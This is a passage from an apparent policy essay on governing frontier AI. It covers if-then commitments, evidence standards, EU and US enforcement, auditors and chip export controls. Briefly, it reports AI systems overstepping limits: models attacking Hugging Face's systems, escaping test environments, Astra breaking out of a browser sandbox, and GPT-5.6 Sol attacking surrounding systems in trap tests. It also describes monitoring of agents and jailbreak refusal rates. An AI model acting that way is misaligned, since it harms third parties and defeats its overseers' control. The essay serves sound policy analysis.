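Institutions also need modellers, data on how policies work, and a minister willing to defend a policy that no single forecast shows to be best. Planners on the Colorado River have used the method, but they had about a century of flow records. A ministry without such resources could still follow Xavier's recommendation to check that each rule would remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates.

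### If-then commitments

People who disagree about whether a danger will appear may agree about what to do if it does. IFP argues that some of the dispute over slowing automated AI research comes from different predictions of how much automation is possible, so agreeing on concrete thresholds could allow a compromise. Under its proposal, if automated research passed a threshold for severe risk, the government would encourage companies to move computing power and staff away from the riskiest work. Companies could use these resources for safety research, for strengthening society's defences, or for spreading existing AI.

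Whether both camps will sign the commitment depends heavily on how often the test gives false alarms. If the $1 billion precaution takes effect only after a positive test, and that test flags 5% of harmless models, the sceptic, who starts at 0.1%, expects to gain about $29 million from the commitment, and the official who starts at 5% expects to gain $3.9 billion. If the test flags 20% of harmless models, as before, the sceptic expects to lose about $120 million and has good reason to refuse. Spending on a more accurate test can therefore help the two camps agree, as well as improve their knowledge of the risk.

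The parties must also agree on what a result would mean. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Respondents estimated the probability that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. A survey of eighteen people can't settle whether that would happen, but this kind of survey can show in advance whether a result would change anyone's mind.

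A commitment is usable only if it specifies the threshold, who measures it, the action, the deadline and who decides in doubtful cases. Several developers have written policies with most of these parts. But Mengesha points out that these policies treat each hazard separately and have no trigger for some cases, such as a model that escapes its developer's control but cannot improve itself. Developers can also rewrite their own policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it weakened its promise to pause.

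A government that wants to use if-then rules needs testers it trusts and the legal power to act as soon as a threshold is crossed. It also has to stick to those rules after a false alarm. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed dangers let harm build up unnoticed.

### Rules with review dates

Some thresholds will be wrong, so a rule should also have a date on which officials must reconsider it. Xavier recommends reviews every three or six months, covering incidents, near misses, model updates and changes in how much AI systems do on their own. The interval matters because, at the threefold yearly growth in task length that Bengio and colleagues reported, models would handle tasks about 1.3 times as long after three months and 27 times as long after three years.

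Lawmakers can let a rule stand until someone changes it, or make it lapse unless they renew it. A lapse date prevents a useless restriction from staying in force just because no one repeals it, but it also means a good rule can expire because the legislature is deadlocked. It makes more sense for an expensive restriction based on limited evidence than for a cheap reporting requirement.

Frequent reviews of a rule are of little use if only the legislature can change its text. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, recommends definitions that regulators can update faster than lawmakers can amend a statute. The regulator then needs staff and current data for these reviews. It also has to withstand lobbying, because each review gives companies another chance to push for a narrower rule, and an official who can tighten a definition can usually loosen it too.

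### Low-regret measures

Some measures are worth taking on almost anyone's estimate of the danger. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, summarise the IFP report they led. They want any policy on automated AI research to meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
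- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear.
- It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

Funding for testing is the easiest decision to justify before the evidence is complete. IFP wants Congress to give the Commerce Department's testing centre at least $84 million a year. That would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $200 billion catastrophe by about 0.04 percentage points. Better defences against hackers and epidemics are also easy to justify, since those threats exist without advanced AI.

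Other items on IFP's list, such as tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, fit the label less well. The controls would immediately cost American and allied firms sales, and might make China less willing to work on joint guidelines for AI risk, which IFP also wants. Whether people expect to regret the controls depends on how they expect China to respond, and they disagree about that as much as they do about AI.

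Winter and Bullock propose something similar under the name "radical optionality". They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now, but build the institutions, legal powers and information sources they would need to regulate well later. Building these takes a long time, so a government that waits until the need is obvious may start too late. Winter and Bullock criticise reliance on the market because companies don't bear the full cost of large-scale harm. They also criticise the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a grave threat without waiting for scientific certainty, because it offers little guidance on exactly what to regulate.

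Their claim that almost any measure is worth its cost if it slightly improves the odds is too broad, because the same reasoning would support the heavy restrictions they reject. Their measures also include mandatory testing before release, which could delay a company's products, so the burden would not fall only on taxpayers, contrary to what they suggest.

All low-regret measures depend on a legislature paying for preparation before there is a crisis. IFP's political argument for this spending is that frightened voters may otherwise push lawmakers into crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres. But extra capacity doesn't by itself stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. At some point an official has to use that capacity, and must then decide how much evidence is enough to act.

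### How much evidence should a rule need?

Some people want costly rules to wait until someone has demonstrated the harm. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took roughly this position in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that new rules should wait until we understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

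Marginal risk is a good test of whether a restriction will work. If attackers can do the same damage with other tools, restricting one model averts very little of the loss. In the opening example, a precaution that averts less than 0.5% of the loss costs more than it saves, even if the attack is certain. But requiring proof of harm before acting is harder to justify, because for some dangers that proof would come only with the catastrophe.

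*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt certain rules immediately. It distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to provide a nutrition label is a process rule. Limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but it strengthens the case for process rules.

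"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 process measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place, while the UK and the United States each had one, a government institute. California has since added several through SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047. He evidently found it easier to accept a law that mostly produces information.

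Casper and colleagues' best argument is that evidence won't accumulate on its own while governments wait. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Requiring companies to keep such records would remove much of the advantage of not knowing about the dangers.

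A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. Those nine successes alone could not have ruled out a failure rate of 28% per flight at the usual 95% confidence level.

Their comparison with tobacco is less convincing. They compare recent calls for more evidence about AI to similar statements from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels, and report that five of the 17 signatories of one such call had industry ties not disclosed in it. Those ties are a good reason to check the argument, but they don't refute it. By 1965 researchers already had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, while in 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI would cause mass casualties, so saying that the evidence is incomplete can be a fair description of AI even if it was an evasion about smoking.

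Casper and colleagues also understate the burden on companies. Registering a model is mostly paperwork, but an outside risk assessment takes skilled people and may delay a release. Companies also worry that what they report now will be used to justify restrictions later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive. That is a fair answer if officials can interpret the information competently, but many are not yet equipped to do so.

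Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which Casper and colleagues quote, that estimating the chance of catastrophe from AGI is meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* favours resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from failures and attacks, over restrictions aimed at speculative risks. For example, protecting a hospital's computers makes it safer whether an attacker uses an American model, a foreign one or none, and people can agree on this without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

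However, if nobody can estimate p, nobody can say that it is below 1%, yet an official who declines the precaution in the opening example is acting as though it were. Resilience also works best against harms from which people can recover, and it takes time to build. A company that gives a powerful hacking model to defenders a few months before everyone else is restricting access to give them that time, so restriction and resilience conflict less than they appear to in the debate.

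### OpenAI and Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply one of its own if-then commitments while the results were still coming in. Its Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" this level for its unreleased model Astra.

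OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra was dangerous. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions wherever the model worked as an agent. It accepted a high rate of false alarms because it thought missing a real danger would be much worse. Its daily procedures reflect the same preference. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

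OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. The July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models broke into that company's systems, prompted the two-week pause, while the threshold for Astra led to additional controls. Monitoring takes considerable computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

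By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI made a second test from 20 more recently published flaws. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the host computer.

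OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release, but at first it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. When tested with attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. At Astra's rate, someone making ten independent attempts would still have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once, so OpenAI also relies on other layers, such as automated filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts.

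It also set traps based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging if Astra didn't recognise the traps, but outsiders can't easily find out whether it did.

The commitment worked in the sense that a threshold written long before the result led the company to change its actions within a day. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the safeguards and approved the release. Like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it also had reason to tolerate more risk than the public would.

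### The restriction of Mythos and Fable

Two months earlier, the US government had made the opposite kind of decision, one with legal force but no published threshold. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

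The department did not explain its concern in the letter. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. The source turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the attack code. If this is right, the marginal risk was close to zero, and the order averted almost nothing while cutting off a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people.

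More charitably, officials may have feared that if there was one way around the safeguards, there were others, and that some would unlock the abilities of Mythos. They may also have had intelligence they could not share. A temporary order is a sensible response to such a fear, because officials can lift it later but cannot undo an attack. But the public account of the evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which had reason to play the evidence down, and the government published nothing to check that account against.

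On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but he did not name a measurement that had changed.

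The department's own testing centre could have supplied one. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that was their view of the old safeguards, it gives the original order little support. The centre's head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but Transformer reports that it was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who pressed the department to work with the company on reopening access. The centre was also only marginally involved when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

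Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first of these. A government could turn the scale into an if-then rule by attaching an action to each level, but it would be unwise to let the companies alone set the levels.

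Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The order probably rested instead on a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department had regularly used such private letters to restrict chip sales to particular buyers, but never to bar all foreigners from a product. Just Security warns that one-off private orders may be the department's only tool unless the government considers broader safety rules.

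## Making rules binding through audits, penalties and market access

A developer that knows exactly what the law requires can still decide that breaking it pays. Economists usually analyse this choice in the way Gary Becker did in his 1968 essay on crime and punishment. Let G be what a company gains from a breach, p the probability that an authority detects and punishes it, F the fine, and L the company's other losses if punished, such as lost sales. A company that cares only about money complies when

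p(F + L) > G.

For a developer with a yearly turnover of $50 billion, the largest fine the EU can impose is roughly 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion. If the company has a 20% chance of being fined and would lose nothing else, the fine deters only breaches worth less than $0.3 billion. If skipping a month of safety tests let the company release a model early and earn an extra $0.4 billion, it would come out $0.1 billion ahead on average.

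A 20% chance of punishment is not especially pessimistic. An authority has to notice the breach, prove it, and be willing to act on it. If each step is 60% likely once the previous one has happened, the chance of punishment is about 22%.

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. The developer takes in that much about every ten minutes, so the fine has almost no effect on it. With a 20% chance of punishment, the expected fine is $200,000, which deters only breaches worth less than that. Even if punishment were certain, the fine would not deter a breach worth more than $1 million.

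Losing customers can cost a developer more than a fine. If the EU supplies a fifth of the developer's turnover, a three-month ban from the EU market would cost $2.5 billion in sales. With the same 20% chance of being penalised, adding this loss to the $1.5 billion fine would deter breaches worth up to $0.8 billion to the developer, instead of $0.3 billion. The lost sales figure slightly overstates the loss because the company would also save the cost of serving those customers, but some customers may never return, which would add to the loss.

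Penalties for causing a catastrophe would deter less than their size suggests. A company worth $200 billion cannot lose more than that, even if it does $1 trillion of damage. Laws on advanced AI therefore mostly punish developers for failing to take precautions, such as running a test or sending a report, so somebody has to check whether developers took them.

### The EU's powers over developers

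The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). It prefers to start with informal talks about compliance. If those fail, it can use a series of formal powers, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes as designed to escalate.

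| Power | What the Commission can do | Condition or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and other information needed to judge compliance | It must state the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines |
| Evaluation | Test the model, or appoint experts to do so | The information so far is insufficient, or the scientific panel has warned of a systemic risk |
| Corrective order | Require the developer to comply or reduce a risk | The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding |
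| Market restriction | Limit sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it | For the most serious cases |
| Fine | Take up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer sees preliminary findings and can reply |

The power to evaluate could give the European Commission far better access than most outside testers get. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets it request model weights, source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. In May, before it had these powers, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without obtaining access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

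If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings that might lead to a fine. This is probably its strongest power, because it can take effect while the model still matters. It would stop European sales but not a California company's internal use of the model, and nobody could recall weights the developer had already published.

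Fines take much longer. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages, and can see the documents behind them. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each new step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. It may act faster in practice, but the closest precedent still took two years. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. By the time the Commission imposes a fine, an AI model can be obsolete and the managers who released it may have left.

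### What the Commission has used since August

Reports differ on when the Commission first used its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August 2026. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he is well placed to know. The legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes and dates to the weekend of 29 August.

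There was also some doubt about whether companies had to answer. The Commission titled the document "Simple request for information", and its spokesman played it down as a simple request, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. The AI Act's rules on certain finished AI systems let a company ignore a "simple" request but not one made by formal decision. The rule for general-purpose models makes no such distinction. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and under its *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to do so. The requests were therefore binding despite their title, and the fine for ignoring one can reach the full 3%, not just the 1% that Christoph gives.

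The requests covered model safety and security, including how developers use outside experts to test models and monitor them after release. They also covered copyright, since many recipients had not published the required summary of their training data.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

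Virkkunen's explanation, in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), shows how much the Commission still depends on the companies for information. She told journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The threat of a fine can make a company disclose the incidents it knows about, but not those it failed to notice. The Commission could treat poor monitoring as negligence, but it would first have to learn of the incident some other way.

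The companies may also dispute whether the Act applies. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, while the models in these incidents were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's response that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would once a model got out and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. If a court rejected this reading, the chance of punishment for such an incident would be close to zero, however large the fine.

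On 9 November Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible later step, although Punto Informatico calls the Commission's questions an investigation. By late November the Commission had announced no evaluation, order or fine under these rules. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups urge the Commission to use its remaining powers and to build the means to check developers' claims about compute and test results. Starting with questions was reasonable for an office with a few dozen people working on advanced models. But companies will learn little about how likely punishment is until the Commission challenges an answer.

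### State laws in the United States

American states have passed duties similar to some of the EU's, with much smaller penalties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish reports on new models, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents |
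| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |

Illinois legislators have taken up their own bill, SB 315. Neither California nor New York requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

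The New York legislature originally passed penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, then reduced them in negotiations with the governor. The original penalties would have deterred the largest developers little more than the reduced ones. If the chance of punishment is 20%, a $30 million fine deters only breaches worth less than $6 million to the developer.

SB 53 could affect what companies do because it makes a developer's own published framework enforceable. A developer breaks the law if it skips tests it promised to run or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Proof of either violation could hurt the company more than the fine, because customers, investors and plaintiffs could use it. But the law is less effective against weak commitments, and a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

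### Licensed private auditors

An attorney general's office has few people who can tell whether a developer followed its safety framework. One proposal, which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark called a "regulatory market", is for private auditors to check this under public supervision. The legislature or an agency sets the results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk, and licenses private organisations that show they can test for them. Each developer must hire a licensed auditor, which examines the developer's models and practices and decides whether to certify them. The government checks the auditors' work and can revoke their licences.

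Private auditors can pay market salaries and update their methods without waiting for a new statute. Relying on them would relieve some of the government's shortage of expertise, though the agency would still need enough skilled people to recognise a bad audit.

California legislators have considered two parts of this design. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify models. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of auditor misconduct. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would add federal licensing.

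The defence in SB 813 would reward companies for certification, which might attract developers that a $1 million fine would not influence. It would also reduce L, the company's other losses, because people harmed by a certified model would find it harder to win in court. This could be a fair exchange if the auditor was careful, but a lax auditor would let the developer face less liability without having taken the precautions.

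Competition for clients gives auditors a reason to be lax. Suppose an audit costs $20 million, and failing it causes a delay that costs the developer $100 million. A strict auditor fails 30% of models and a lenient one fails 5%. Hiring the strict auditor costs the developer $50 million on average, compared with $25 million for the lenient one. The lenient auditor could double its fee to $40 million and still be cheaper, at an average of $45 million.

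In a 2013 paper, Victor Bennett and colleagues found that private garages in New York State passed more cars on emissions tests when they had more competitors nearby. Drivers could take their business elsewhere after a failure. There would be far fewer AI auditors than garages, but each developer would be a much more valuable client than a driver, so losing one could hurt an auditor more.

A regulator can apply the deterrence condition to auditors too. If leniency earns an auditor an extra $20 million and its licence is worth $200 million, the chance of losing the licence has to exceed 10% to deter it. The regulator could raise the chance to that level by repeating a sample of audits. This works only if the regulator is willing to revoke a licence, which is difficult when there are only three or four auditors and every developer needs an audit.

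It would be better if developers did not choose their own auditors. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more truthfully when they were assigned at random and paid from a common fund. The EU's procedure goes partway. The Commission picks the experts for its own evaluations, but developers still find the outside experts they must use for their own risk assessments. When the Commission picks an expert, it has to consider any contract the expert had with a developer in the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify them. A strict ban might leave hardly anyone to choose from, since the most experienced evaluators have worked with the main developers.

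### Export controls on chips

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, with severe penalties for violations. A company that breaks these controls can face a civil fine of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A person who breaks them deliberately can go to prison for up to 20 years.

If a smuggler's profit is 30% of the value of a shipment, a fine of twice the value should deter smuggling once the chance of punishment passes 15%. Yet smuggling of AI chips has been common. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A range that wide means that little was known about the chance of getting caught.

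The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, had a budget of about $191 million in 2024, and AI chips were a small part of the work it covered. Grunewald and Fist noted that the bureau had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, although much of the smuggling went through Southeast Asia. Smugglers also use shell companies, which can close before anyone collects a fine.

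Prosecutions have since become larger. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case over at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. One company and its owner had already pleaded guilty. Assuming a price of $25,000 a chip, that is 6,400 chips, or less than 5% of the middle estimate for 2024. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion in sales. If prosecutors can prove the charges, a few large cases may deter more than many small ones, because big suppliers have more to lose and can't disappear.

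Even a large penalty may be too small to deter violations. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for unlicensed sales to the Chinese company Huawei. The US Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that this was more than twice Seagate's profit from the sales. A fine of twice the profit deters a company only if the company thinks its chance of being punished is above 50%.

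Control policy has also been unstable. On the day the Justice Department announced the H200 case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A smuggler or supplier who expects a rule to change has less reason to fear breaking it, even if there are good reasons for the change.

Breaches of rules for AI developers may be easier to trace to a culprit than breaches of chip controls, but harder to prove. There are only a few leading developers and their locations are well known, so an authority doesn't have to track them through shell companies. But deciding whether a safety test was adequate takes judgement, while an inspector checking chips can count them.

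### Objections to tougher enforcement

Small companies complain that they can't afford audits and lawyers. A $2 million audit costs a company with a turnover of $50 billion 0.004% of that turnover, but it costs a company with a turnover of $20 million 10%. The EU's formula for fines adds to the problem, because the ceiling is never below €15 million, which is 75% of annual turnover for a company that makes €20 million a year. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a small company is unlikely to pay anything near the ceiling, but it can't rule that out.

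The usual way to protect small companies is to apply the expensive duties only to large developers, as SB 53 does with its $500 million revenue threshold. This works well for small companies, but it leaves a gap because one of them could build a dangerous model as training gets cheaper. An authority could close much of this gap at little cost by asking small developers for a short notice of what they are building and auditing only the few whose answers are worrying.

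Foreign retaliation worries European officials more. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law for digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. His administration had already barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed the EU's platform rules, from entering the United States. Such threats can weaken deterrence even if they don't stop any fines. If they make the Commission half as likely to punish the developer in the opening example, the largest breach it deters falls from $0.3 billion to $0.15 billion.

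Cutting off market access can also hurt the customers who lose the product. In June the American order on Mythos and Fable cut off European users, and Virkkunen responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as quoted in The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). A European ban on an American model would likewise hurt European businesses that had built products on it, so the developer may doubt that the Commission would impose one.

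Researchers and campaigners who wrote to the Commission before enforcement began replied that the regime's credibility depends on using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She is right that companies learn to ignore a regulator that never acts, but they would do the same if an early fine collapsed in court. A narrow order to fix one proven fault would be a safer start than a large fine, and harder for Washington to portray as a tax on American success.

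Governments may also use these powers against companies they dislike. The administration was already hostile to the developer targeted by the export order on Mythos and Fable, and the government published no evidence for the order. This doesn't prove that politics motivated the order, but it shows why a company might not believe the official reason. A company that expects punishment for its politics gains less by following the safety rules. Under the deterrence condition, punishing companies that comply weakens deterrence as much as sparing those that don't, because companies' only reason to comply is the difference in how the two groups are treated.

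Published thresholds, written reasons and a right of appeal make it harder to use penalties and bans selectively. The EU offers all three before a fine becomes final, and its Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The safeguards are weaker for an emergency ban, which the Commission can impose before the developer has seen any formal findings. That may be unavoidable when the danger is urgent, but a short expiry date would force the Commission to justify the ban with better evidence or lift it.

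### Federal preemption and the courts

In the United States, much depends on whether the state laws remain in force. Under the constitutional doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. Congress could set a federal minimum and let states go further, or it could set the only permitted standard.

A single standard has advantages. California and New York define incidents differently and set different deadlines for reporting them, and the legal work needed to handle those differences doesn't make anyone safer. But if Congress preempts the state duties without replacing them with federal ones, companies will face no penalty for violating them.

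President Trump cannot override state AI laws by executive order. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, where it has to show that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute, so there are fewer federal provisions for a state law to conflict with. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

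After the November 2026 elections, neither preemption nor a strong federal law can pass without support from both parties. The podcast host Rob Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which he thinks an AI safety bill could get. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, or every Democrat plus 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. He expects more support for narrower measures, including stronger export controls and action against chip smuggling. A preemption bill would also need 60 Senate votes, though its supporters could try to attach it to a defence or spending bill that Congress has to pass.

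Courts would also defer less to a federal regulator than they once did. From 1984, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a doctrine known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. If Congress told an agency to regulate models that pose a "catastrophic risk" without defining the term, a developer could argue that the term didn't cover its model, and the judge would not have to give the agency's view any special weight.

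Congress can still let an agency define a term, as long as it does so clearly. Winter and Bullock's proposal for definitions that regulators can update quickly would need clear wording in the statute. Penalties may be harder to protect. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, also from 2024, the Court held that the securities regulator could not impose fines for fraud through its own judges, because the defendant had a right to a jury. If courts extend this to AI rules, a federal agency would have to win a trial before it could fine a developer, making punishment slower and less likely. Neither ruling weakens California's attorney general much, since penalties under SB 53 already go through the state's courts.

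Congress exempted export controls from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a company has fewer grounds to challenge an order like the one on Mythos than it would have to challenge a published safety rule. This gives an administration that wants to act quickly a reason to use export law, even when the danger has little to do with exports.

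## Coordination among AI companies

Companies can take precautions together without waiting for legislatures and courts. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Its members compare ways of testing for dangerous abilities, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum does not limit how fast its members develop new models.

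### What companies can agree on

Warnings are the easiest information for AI companies to share. If one company finds a trick that gets past its model's safeguards, rivals can quickly check whether it works on their own models, and the company that reports it gives away little of commercial value.

Shared tests are harder to coordinate on because someone has to pay for them. Suppose a good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons costs $50 million to build and would save each of five companies $20 million. Together they would save $100 million, but none would build it alone. If they split the cost, each pays $10 million and comes out $10 million ahead, yet each would do better if the other four paid. Security standards have a similar problem. A company that protects its model weights from thieves pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company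 whom the stolen model would have harmed.

According to Mengesha, companies also benefit from keeping their plans vague, because a precise trigger for action weakens their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Mengesha expects them to resist real constraints unless the rules seem fair and apply equally to their rivals.

Slowing down is the hardest thing to agree on, because it requires the biggest sacrifice and rivals can't easily check it. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express points out that nobody outside a data centre can tell whether it is training the next model or answering users' questions.

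### Anthropic's promise to pause

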